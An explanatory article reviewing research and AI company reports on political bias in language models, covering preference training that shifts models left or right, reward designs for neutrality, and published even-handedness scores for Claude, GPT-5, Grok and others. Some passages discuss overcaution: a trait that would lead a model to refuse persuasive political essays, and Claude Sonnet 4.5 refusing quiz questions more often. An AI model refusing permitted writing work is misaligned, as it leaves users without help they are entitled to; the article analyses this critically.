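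We can only infer whether a political lean would pass through as easily. The language models in this test learned by imitating selected answers, and a reinforcement learning loop might transmit more of the bias or distort it. But the same work has one result about politics. When the researchers increased the reward for helpfulness, some models' political answers became more liberal, most clearly for Gemma when the reward also strongly favoured conservative arguments. A reward with no political purpose can evidently shift political lean, at least in some models.

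### Moving a model to one side on purpose

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to lean left or right. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning parts of Reddit. A larger Llama model filtered the posts, turned each into an instruction, and wrote one answer that fitted the chosen ideology and one that did not. This gave about 2,800 preference pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left. The researchers then trained the models with DPO and LoRA on a single graphics processor.

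One pair from the right-leaning set is about how the writer checks the credibility of sources. In the accepted answer, the writer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart. In the rejected answer, the writer relies on the *New York Times* and the BBC, but also recommends cross-checking several sources and using fact-checking sites. DPO compares whole answers, so training on this pair discourages cross-checking as well as reliance on left-coded outlets.

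Both models moved in the intended direction. GPT-4 rated their answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the right-trained models' scores rose towards 20. Scores on the Political Compass Test also moved. The test prompts covered only the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. The results therefore show that the models would declare a side, but give little evidence of how they would handle a neutral question about rents.

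*From Constitutions to Control* is a later and better test of whether such a shift generalises. The researchers trained three models on 18 groups of political topics and tested them on 7 others, including abortion, guns and climate. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less moved all three to the right on the unseen topics as well. The fine-tuned models covered about as wide a range of political lean as the existing models used for comparison.

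*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests that ordinary preference data does not necessarily have political effects. It tracked the values in models' answers through post-training and found that widely used preference datasets changed those values little or not at all. The accepted and rejected answers in these datasets express much the same values, so the model can learn almost nothing about values by comparing them. When the researchers made synthetic pairs with a wide gap in values, as in PoliTune, preference training did change the values in the model's answers.

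### Why neutrality is a harder target

Preference training requires choosing the better response in each pair. If the goal is a conservative model, the conservative essay is the better one on every issue, and being more conservative never makes an essay worse. There is no such rule for choosing between two partisan essays when the goal is neutrality.

DPO would have no effect if a trainer tried to solve this by letting each side win half the time. Let d be how much training has raised the log-probability of the essay for the rent cap, minus how much it has raised that of the essay against it. When the essay for the cap wins, the loss is −log σ(βd), where σ is the logistic function and β is a fixed positive number. When the other essay wins, the loss is −log σ(−βd). Their sum is smallest when d is zero, which leaves the odds between the essays the same as in the starting model. A model that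 argued for the cap 90% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. Training for neutrality therefore requires rewarding a third type of answer, and somebody has to decide what that answer looks like.

Neutrality is also harder to detect than a shift. On GPT-4's scale from 0 to 20, a rise from 6 to 18 is a clear shift to the right even if the judge misplaces the centre by a few points. But a score of 10 could come from a balanced answer, a refusal or a rambling reply with no position. Similarly, the political scale in *From Constitutions to Control* gives zero both to answers that favour neither side and to answers that the judge cannot interpret. A judge that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning text, as Sakhawat and colleagues found some models do, would also misplace the zero point. That error matters much less when the question is only whether a model has shifted.

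### Pretraining or post-training?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that models' political lean comes from pretraining, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They used language models to classify large samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Olmo 3 is the only model in the study for which they had both pretraining and post-training data.

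| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Pretraining, final stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way on policy questions as its later versions, though often more weakly. Across the models in the study, positions on eight policy areas had an average correlation of 0.88 with positions in the training data. But the pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's positions would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well.

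Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B 46 questions from a large US election survey, then repeated the test with a later edition of the survey. The base models mostly scored near the political centre. The post-trained versions all scored between 1.0 and 3.4 points further left, near the average strong Democrat, who scored about −3 on the first survey. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near zero and their post-trained versions clearly to the left. It found that size made little difference among open post-trained models, so the size trend that Fulay and colleagues saw in reward models may not extend to finished assistants.

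A base model can score near the centre without being neutral. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an earlier Olmo base model answered "no" to every question. The Llama 70B base model did better, but its probability of answering "yes" stayed close to 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The post-trained version had a standard deviation of 41 points, because it answered some questions with a firm yes and others with a firm no. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded one base model that always chose whichever option came first. The base models they kept mostly gave the same answer when the options were reordered, but those answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, which is closer to the switching model in the rent example than to the balanced one.

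The two sets of findings are compatible if pretraining leaves a slight political lean and post-training makes it consistent. A base model that supports a policy with 55% probability looks almost neutral. Training it to answer decisively could turn this into steady support, even with no political content in the data. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, which has six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, would push it further. However, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) provides some evidence against a role for the post-training data. It examined models' positions on US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation with the political lean of that data.

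Within post-training, the preference stage may matter less than supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that ordinary preference data then mostly reinforces them. The 4.5-to-1 ratio in Olmo 3's DPO data does not contradict this. DPO trains a model on the difference between accepted and rejected answers, and the ratio can be high even if both answers in each pair lean left equally. Outsiders cannot repeat these comparisons on GPT-5.5 or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their base models.

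## Does rewarding neutrality make a model more neutral?

*Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to reduce political bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The rewards came from either a classifier or word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Bias fell on the paper's own metrics and according to human evaluators, and the text stayed readable.

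Two recent studies apply the idea to larger models, but they define a neutral answer differently. If a user asked for arguments in favour of a rent cap, for example, researchers at Google would reward their model for also giving the arguments against it. The Center for AI Safety would mark that answer down and reward its model for making the case the user asked for.

### Google's 300 rated answers

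*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) adapts its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy, which aims to "describe disputes, but not engage in them". The paper departs from that policy by giving widespread moral positions the same standing as scientific studies. It also leaves out topics on which scientists agree.

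Four writers (a Catholic, a Jew, a Muslim and an atheist) wrote 300 questions and answers on 89 topics that divide Americans, and criticised one another's drafts. They deliberately biased some answers to give the reward model bad examples. At least three annotators then scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as neutral. For example, on lowering the drinking age, an answer complaining that 18-year-olds can enlist but not drink scored 0. An answer that described only the movement for a lower age scored 2, and one that gave the main argument on each side scored 4.

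A manuscript version, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025), identifies the trained model as Google's PaLM 2 and the judge as Gemini 1.5. PaLM 2 could already follow instructions, so the experiment fine-tuned an assistant rather than a base model. The test used 1,190 new questions, made by putting 119 topics into ten templates. Of these topics, 89 came from training and 30 were new, such as gerrymandering and nuclear energy. The templates ranged from "Tell me more about…" to requests for one side's arguments. The judge decided whether each answer's style was neutral, yes or no.

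The researchers tried three methods, alone and together:

- **Instruction:** a short text before the question that defines a neutral style and asks for it.
- **Imitation:** supervised fine-tuning on the 132 best-rated answers.
- **Reward:** reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on all 300 ratings.

The table gives the results when both kinds of training used LoRA. The last two columns cover the trained topics and come from two additional LLM judges.

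| Method | Neutral, trained topics | Neutral, new topics | Has supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 43.0% | 56.4% | 36.6% |
| Instruction | 80.6% | 79.7% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Reward | 48.5% | 50.7% | 61.5% | 27.5% |
| Imitation | 91.8% | 90.0% | 51.5% | 37.3% |
| Instruction and reward | 83.6% | 84.3% | 44.4% | 27.3% |
| Instruction and imitation | 96.9% | 97.7% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
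| Imitation and reward | 93.6% | 94.0% | 68.7% | 12.5% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 8.3% |

### What the reward added

Reinforcement learning, the method in the paper's title, contributed little to the neutrality score. It added 9 points to the untreated model and only 2 points to a model that already had the instruction and imitation. Averaged over the six possible orders of adding the three methods, imitation accounts for 33 of the 59 points gained on the trained topics, the instruction for 22 and the reward for 4. But over the whole test, adding the reward to the other two methods cut the number of failed answers from 35 to 11.

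Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, which may be why it did so little alone. To check the reward model, Hoffmann and colleagues also had the untrained PaLM 2 write ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. If every answer had an independent 40% chance of being neutral, more than 99% of questions would have at least one neutral answer among the ten. But only 54% of the answers they kept were neutral. The reward model probably didn't cause this shortfall, because it separated neutral from biased examples almost perfectly. More likely, PaLM 2 was nearly always neutral on some questions and almost never on others, such as requests for one side's arguments. All ten answers to such a request would be one-sided, leaving no neutral answer to select. Training the model to imitate two-sided replies solves this problem.

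The reward improved the content of the answers more than their neutrality score. The instruction alone doubled the neutrality score, but the share of answers with supporting details fell from 56% to 37%, and the share that oversimplified rose from 37% to 58%. This is consistent with PaLM 2 adopting the format of "some people believe, others believe" without much to put in it. Adding the reward to the instruction and imitation raised the share with supporting details from 58% to 85% and reduced the share that oversimplified from 31% to 8%. A developer who cared only about the neutrality score could have stopped at imitation.

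The gains held on new topics when the researchers used LoRA. When they trained all the weights by imitation and added the instruction, neutrality fell only from 95% on trained topics to 92% on new ones, but the share of answers with supporting details fell from 80% to 54%. With so few examples, LoRA's small correction to the weights seems to generalise better than a full update.

A more detailed answer is not necessarily more accurate. In one sample answer, the fully trained model wrote that the US tax authority classified cryptocurrency as property in 2022, but the correct year is 2014. A judge that checks only for specific information would count this error as a supporting detail. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models produce made-up facts, and doubt that training on so few examples can prevent it.

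A model that scores this high is also less useful to some users. Three of the ten templates explicitly ask for arguments on one side. Even if all the failures on trained topics came from those three, the judge still rated about 97% of the fully trained model's answers to such requests as neutral. In one sample, a user endorses factory farming and asks for arguments in its favour. PaLM 2 with the instruction listed four. The fully trained model gave two, followed them with objections about cruelty and climate change, and concluded that the decision was "a complex one with both pros and cons". That reply is reasonable for a user who is still deciding, but it gives little help with preparing for a debate.

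### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues treat that kind of reply as a failure. In May 2026 they published Political Consistency Training, a method meant to make a model equally helpful and equally fair in its language on both sides of a dispute. They tried it on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using GRPO and LoRA.

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model reviewed about 1,000 of them and kept roughly 500 that divide the American left and right. Phan and colleagues then wrote 500 open prompts and 500 directed prompts. Open prompts have the form "Tell me about [topic]." Directed prompts are questions about how good or bad something associated with one side is.

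For each open prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors. It was told to write one as a secret left-wing activist who slants the answer while appearing neutral, and the other as a right-wing activist doing the same. The anchors contain no open advocacy and are not supposed to contain false claims, so they show the judge what subtle slant on that topic looks like.

During training, Qwen wrote answers to the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. On open prompts, the judge placed each answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as balanced. It also scored the answer's substance from 0 to 2. On directed prompts, it used different criteria to score helpfulness from 0 to 5. GRPO then made answers with higher rewards more likely.

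Despite its name, the method rewards each of Qwen's answers separately and never compares the answers to two opposing prompts. The answers should still become consistent, because training moves answers on both sides towards the same target.

### Why the reward multiplies two scores

It is easy to write a balanced answer to an open prompt by saying nothing of substance. To discourage such answers, Phan and colleagues convert the slant and substance scores into points and multiply them. A slant score of 3 earns 4 points, a score of 2 or 4 earns 2, and a score of 1 or 5 earns 1. Substance scores of 0, 1 and 2 earn 0, 1 and 3 points, so an answer that scores 0 for substance gets a total of 0 whatever its slant.

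Suppose the prompt is "Tell me about rent control" and Qwen writes the five answers below. The last column shows what would happen if the points were added instead.

| Answer | Points for balance | Points for substance | Product (the reward) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a reasoned verdict | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Balanced, but ends with "the debate continues" | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Balanced list of facts with no evaluation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
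| Somewhat left-wing, with a reasoned verdict | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Strongly left-wing, with a reasoned verdict | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With addition, the list of facts and the strongly left-wing answer tie at 4 points. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the model would learn nothing from a group containing only those two kinds of answer. With multiplication, the list of facts scores zero however balanced it is, so the model can't gain by hedging. The best answer scores twice as much as the next best, compared with 7 points to 5 under addition.

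This choice means that the reward ranks a strongly slanted answer with a verdict above a dry, balanced account, even though many readers would call the balanced account more neutral. It also pushes the model to give verdicts on subjects such as Nancy Pelosi, one of the paper's example topics. OpenAI's evaluation counts a political opinion in the model's own voice as a fault, so a model trained this way might do badly on it. Phan and colleagues do not report results on that evaluation.

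Directed prompts have a simpler reward. Helpfulness scores from 0 to 5 earn −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2 points. If the prompt is "Tell me how good rent control is", a list of pros and cons should score 1 or 2, which loses points. A direct case with specific evidence scores 4 and earns 1 point. An answer scores 5 if it also addresses strong objections in a measured tone while keeping its position.

Phan and colleagues train on both kinds of prompt because a model trained only for balance or only for helpfulness could do poorly on the other. They report two scores for the same reason.

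### What changed in Qwen3-14B

Phan and colleagues tested Qwen before and after training, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The first two rows are their own measures, and the third is Anthropic's public test of even-handedness.

| Test | Before training | After training | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
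| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These gains are large for a model with only 14 billion weights and about 1,000 training prompts. They also required no imitation stage, whereas reinforcement learning alone did little for PaLM 2. Qwen is a newer model and may already have produced some good answers for the reward to strengthen. Qwen's judge was a large commercial model with detailed instructions rather than a reward model trained on 300 ratings. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

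Qwen's Helpfulness Consistency score of 95.1% is too high to hide a large gap between the two sides, as a middling score could. Even if Qwen scored 100% for one side, it would score 90.2% for the other.

The Sentiment Consistency result leaves more room for slant, although training reduced it a great deal. A score of 61.5% means an average bias of 0.77 on the judge's scale from 0 to 2. At least 38% of the trained model's pairs must have shown some bias, and the true share is higher unless every biased pair got the worst score, 2.

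Training on Gemini's scores does not seem to have mainly taught Qwen to match Gemini's scoring quirks, which is a risk of using a single judge. If it had, the gain in Sentiment Consistency should have been clearly largest when Gemini did the scoring. The gain was 39 points with Gemini, 41 with GPT-5.5 and 37 with Claude Opus 4.7, though it was only 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The model may also have benefited from familiar wording, because one of the test's five templates, "Tell me how…", copies the directed training prompts. But Sentiment Consistency rose by 40 points both on that template and on "Argue that…", which was not a training template, so familiar wording doesn't seem to explain the gain. Some of the test's subjects may also appear in the training list, since Phan and colleagues describe no step to remove them.

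Anthropic's test is better evidence of a general change, because another company wrote its prompts and criteria. Refusals on this test fell from 4% to zero, which is too small a change to explain the whole rise in Qwen's score from 82% to 98%. Qwen also volunteered opposing perspectives in 43% of its answers after training, compared with 39% before, so it did not get its score by ignoring the other side.

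### Lives and policies

Phan and colleagues also ran two tests that are very different from the training prompts. One estimates how much a model values the lives of people in different groups. The model chooses between outcomes that affect different numbers of people, and a statistical procedure turns its choices into exchange rates. A rate of 1 means the model values a person from the group as much as a person from the comparison group.

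The paper reports the average distance from equality on a logarithmic scale. The table shows this distance converted into the typical factor by which a group's value differed from the comparison group's.

| Category | Comparison group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |
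| Public figures | The model itself | 35 | 15 |

The valuations moved towards equality in every category, though they remained far from equal for public figures. None of the training prompts asked Qwen to weigh lives, so the training had effects well beyond its subject. It's less clear that the reward for neutrality caused the change, because other fine-tuning might also weaken such preferences. Training a copy of Qwen on an unrelated reward would have tested this. The choices are also forced, as in the political quizzes, so they may not predict what a model writes when it can answer freely.

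The other test is a forced choice between US policy proposals, which places models and politicians on one axis. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, about a sixth of the distance between Biden and Trump. It remained on the Democratic side, level with Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's main text says the training produced more centrist policy preferences, while the figure caption says the model stayed within the same range as before. The result fits a modest move towards the centre, but the paper gives no margin of error for it.

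Phan and colleagues point out that the middle of this axis may not be the consensus position on an issue. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates on policy.

### Could a prompt do the same?

Prompting takes far fewer resources than training. In the Google study, the instruction alone produced about two-thirds of the total gain in neutrality on trained topics. Imitation alone did better, and adding the instruction still raised its score by 5 points.

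Phan and colleagues tested prompting on a different model from the one they trained. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's even-handedness prompt raised its Sentiment Consistency but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency, so the average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%. They conclude that prompting alone does not remove this kind of bias, whereas their training raised both scores.

The test is not quite fair to prompting. Anthropic's prompt tells Claude to end a one-sided piece by presenting opposing perspectives, but the helpfulness judge takes off marks when an answer discusses those perspectives at length. Some of the fall in helpfulness therefore comes from Claude following the prompt. In the Google study, by contrast, the instruction was to write in exactly the style its judge favored. Both results depend on how well the prompt matched the judge, so neither is a good estimate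 of what prompts can do in general.

A better comparison would give the untrained Qwen a prompt that states the criteria behind the reward. Without that, we can't tell how much of Qwen's improvement required training. Phan and colleagues also report no results for a version of Qwen trained only to imitate good example answers, although imitation was the most effective method in the Google study.

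Other work doesn't settle the question. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a prompt asking the model to reason step by step brought slanted summaries close to a neutral baseline. But the slant came from another prompt, and such a slant is presumably easier to undo than one in the model's weights. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with DPO to be neutral gave neutral answers far more often than prompted models did, but only because it had been trained never to take a stance.

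Prompts can also work against neutrality. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave models system prompts with different political framings and measured the ideology of their answers. The framing explained between 88% and 96% of the variation, depending on the axis, and the choice of model explained less than 3%. The prompts were designed to cover the whole ideological range, which inflates the first figure, but a model with firm neutrality training could still have resisted them. It is unknown whether the trained versions of PaLM 2 or Qwen would resist, so a company building a product on one of them could perhaps override the training with a few sentences.

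### Weak points in both studies

In both studies, the test measures much the same things that the model learned to produce. Google defines neutrality in almost identical words in its instruction and in its question to the judge. The judge matched the annotators' labels on 95% of the 300 human-written answers, but the researchers did not check it on answers from the trained models. Its 5% error rate is larger than the 2 points that the reward added to the score, but errors of that size cannot explain the larger effects of imitation and the instruction.

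The Center for AI Safety uses the same list of 38 techniques for the judge that rewards answers to open prompts and the judge that tests for slant. Gemini is the first judge and GPT-5.5 is the second, which guards against the quirks of one model but not against a mistake in the list. Some of the techniques also conflict. Giving one side more space counts as slant, but so does giving equal space to arguments of unequal merit. The judge has to decide which arguments deserve equal treatment, and its own politics could influence that decision.

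The anchors are a more serious concern, because they set the midpoint that the reward treats as balanced. If the left anchor is at −6 and the right anchor at +4 on a scale from −10 to +10, the midpoint is −1, and training would reward a slight lean to the left as perfect balance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that uneven anchors would tilt the model in the same direction. They had an LLM judge check the anchors from four models. It rated 97.6% of Gemini's pairs usable, compared with 100% of Claude's, 99.4% of Grok's and 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But the check covered only whether each anchor leaned in the intended direction and whether the two were easy to tell apart, not whether they were equally far from the centre. The team also did not try anchors written by people, which they suggest for future work.

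Both studies also use topics chosen for the United States. *Clash of Languages* (2026) gives reason to doubt that their results apply in other countries. It had 11 models write arguments for and against various topics in several languages, and estimated where each model's neutral answers fell between the two sides. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that position, and differences between models accounted for 12%. A model that learned balance from English prompts about American politics could well favor one side when prompted in another language. Phan and colleagues expect their method to work elsewhere if developers replace the topics, but they have not tested this.

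All the tests use a single question and answer, but people often reveal their politics during a conversation. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 longer conversations with six commercial systems and randomly varied the user's political identity. All six adapted to the user on a trivial control topic, pineapple on pizza, but five of them did not adapt to any user on climate change or Nazism. A system's behaviour can thus depend on the topic and the user. Google's test covers a little of this, since some of its questions state the user's own view ("I support…, what about you?"). Phan and colleagues list as a limitation that slant may appear only after many turns.

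Neither study asked people to rate the trained model's final answers, although Liu and colleagues had done so with GPT-2 in 2021. Google's human ratings are all of answers its writers produced, apart from the researchers' own reading of five randomly chosen examples. The lack of human ratings matters most for Qwen, because Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides approved of short answers with a paragraph for each side, and Political Consistency Training penalises that format when a prompt asks for an argument for one side. Conservatives and liberals might like Qwen's new answers just as much, but LLM judges can't establish whether they do.

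No independent team appears to have replicated either study, and each trained only one model. Google has released its 300 rated answers but not the weights of PaLM 2, so outsiders can repeat the method only on a different model. Qwen is easier to check because the LoRA correction is public, as shown in FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, a hosting company's page that also lists its main settings, including a rank of 32 and three passes through the training data. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run the trained and untrained versions and show their answers to people who disagree about politics.

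## What do AI companies' own neutrality results show?

The Google and Center for AI Safety studies each tested one model before and after training. The companies behind the best-known assistants usually report a new model's score next to an older model's instead. Their results cover much larger models than Qwen3-14B but provide far less information about the training.

### Anthropic's written traits

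Anthropic is the most open about its method. It uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. Some of the traits it has used since early 2024 concern politics. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

The trait about rhetoric is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own test, which uses prompts for persuasive essays on both sides. A model that followed the trait literally would refuse to write them. If it refused only one side's essay, training meant to make it neutral would have made it less even-handed.

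Another of Claude's intended traits is not expressing personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. This is slightly different from the blanket disclaimer that Anthropic rejected in 2024, because Claude can withhold an opinion without denying that it has one, but users may not notice the difference.

The published traits mostly describe how Claude should behave within one conversation. None of them covers whether two essays written for different people should be equally good. A high score on paired requests could come from Claude generalising from one kind of fairness to another, from unpublished traits, or from the system prompt. Anthropic calls the process experimental and keeps revising the traits, so outsiders can't tell which ones shaped which model.

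### Claude's scores from one version to the next

The table combines the November 2025 results with those in two 2026 Anthropic documents, *An update on our election safeguards* and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a system card, a developer publishes test results for a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get Mythos.

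| Model | Results published | Claude.ai system prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Not stated | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Not stated | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% |

The November and April scores are hard to tell apart. With 1,350 pairs of prompts, chance can move a score near 95% by about 1.2 points in either direction, and Anthropic warns that repeated runs may differ by more than its error margins suggest. Scores are also so close to the maximum that the test can show little further improvement, even for models that still show plenty of slant on the Center for AI Safety's stricter measure.

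In the November runs, Claude had the system prompt from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Its instructions cover much the same behavior as the traits, so the 94% and 95% scores reflect both training and the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% with no system prompt, so a model can do well on this test without one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested.

The September card is more informative because Anthropic tested its models both with and without the prompt. Without it, Mythos 5.1 scored 3.4 points higher than Mythos 5, a gap too large for sampling to explain. Anthropic traces the gain to requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one.

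Refusals fell at the same time, from 5.1% for Mythos 5 to 2.1% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also failed 5.1% of pairs, and Mythos 5.1 failed 1.7%, close to its refusal rate. This doesn't prove that the failures were refusals, but it is what we would expect if the newer model had mostly stopped declining certain jokes and persuasive pieces, without becoming much fairer in the ones it was already willing to write.

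On Claude.ai, with the system prompt, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the improvement in the model itself barely shows. Scores obtained with the prompt, like those of November 2025, can therefore hide a difference between two models' training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, so the September scores do not cover the company's newest models.

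### More mentions of the other side

Claude's readiness to acknowledge opposing views has changed more than its even-handedness. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their even-handedness scores differed by one point. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later.) In May 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as "substantially more likely" than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. By September, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 acknowledged them on Claude.ai more than any other recent Claude model.

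Some of this rise could come from a change in wording. The judge counts sentences with "however" or "although", so one such sentence at the end of an essay might be enough. Anthropic's system prompt asks for such an ending, so a model that had only become better at following instructions would score higher on Claude.ai, even with no new training for neutrality.

### OpenAI's 30% reduction

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on a bias evaluation than its earlier models. It pointed to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and mentioned using the evaluation to find "targeted behavioral fixes", but it gave no details of the training data or reward behind the change.

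The earlier models already had low bias scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI reports worst scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. A 30% cut would lower these to about 0.097 and 0.075, a drop of 0.04 and 0.03.

Whether a drop of that size matters depends on how the bias is spread over the answers. If the average bias score on 500 questions fell from 0.10 to 0.07, every answer might have started with the same slight bias and improved by an amount that few readers would notice. Alternatively, 50 answers might have been completely biased and the other 450 unbiased. In that case, 15 of the 50 would have become unbiased, a large difference for the people who asked those questions. OpenAI's own breakdown fits a pattern between these two. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal questions pulling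 the models furthest from objectivity.

The 30% figure could understate the improvement, because OpenAI's reference answers also score above zero. If they scored 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would close more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the answers that OpenAI presents as objective.

OpenAI's result could also be too favorable, because the grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the two models that improved, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers but reported no results from a grader made by another company. Anthropic tested GPT-5 with a Claude model as the grader and scored it at 89%, but did not test GPT-4o or o3, so its result cannot confirm that GPT-5 improved on them.

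OpenAI also wrote that it wanted an evaluation it could use to "test and train our models". It does not say whether it trained GPT-5 on these questions or on this grader's scores. If it did, the reduction was not measured on a held-out test.

### One answer in ten thousand

OpenAI also ran its grader over a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show any sign of political bias. "All responses" includes recipes, homework and computer code. The overall rate is the share of answers that are political multiplied by the share of those that are biased, so the same 0.01% could describe very different models:

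| Share of answers that are political | Share of political answers that are biased, if the overall rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare, but it doesn't publish what share of questions are slanted or what score an answer needed to count as biased. Users who ask about politics can learn almost nothing from the figure about the answers they will get. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a service that gave a billion answers a day would produce 100,000 biased ones.

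Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reports that OpenAI's researchers said more results from this test would follow in the coming months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for models that became ChatGPT's defaults that month, reports results on mental health, jailbreaks, medical questions and factual errors, but none on political bias. One card isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI has stopped measuring it. The Center for AI Safety scored GPT-5.5 at 90% on Anthropic's test, one point above Anthropic's own score for GPT-5, but the two teams used different judges.

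### Grok, Gemini and Llama

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has publicly promised political changes to it. Brookings recounts a case from July 2025, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The version released the next day named low birth rates. The change steered Grok from one contested answer to another and did not train it to be neutral.

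Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of Grok's political changes, but training may not have been involved, since a developer can also change an answer overnight by editing the system prompt. Brookings cites a *New York Times* analysis in which the July version of Grok answered more than half of a set of political questions further to the right than the May version had.

In late 2025, Brookings also ran its own test, giving seven chatbots two political quizzes with the exact wording of a 2024 study by the researcher David Rozado and comparing the results with his for earlier versions. It asked each question three times in new chats and kept the most common answer. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved to the right, and only on the Political Compass Test. On the Pew Research Center's quiz, it came out as an "establishment liberal". The others still leaned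 left when they answered.

This is compatible with OpenAI's 30% figure, because a model can stop dismissing users' views and stop amplifying their slant while still picking the same quiz answers.

Claude changed most in how often it answered the quiz questions. Sonnet 4 regularly gave an answer, with some context about the debate. Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often, even after several nudges, and sometimes said it was choosing an option arbitrarily because the user insisted. Brookings suspects that Anthropic added safeguards. The trait about not sharing personal opinions would produce similar behaviour, but Anthropic had used traits of this kind since early 2024, so the trait alone does not explain the change between the two models. In Anthropic's own test, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests. It apparently refuses requests for its opinion much more often than requests for political writing.

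On one question in the Pew quiz, respondents rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer, including ones that leaned left on the policy questions. Developers may have trained their models to be careful when a question mentions the parties, without changing how they answer other questions.

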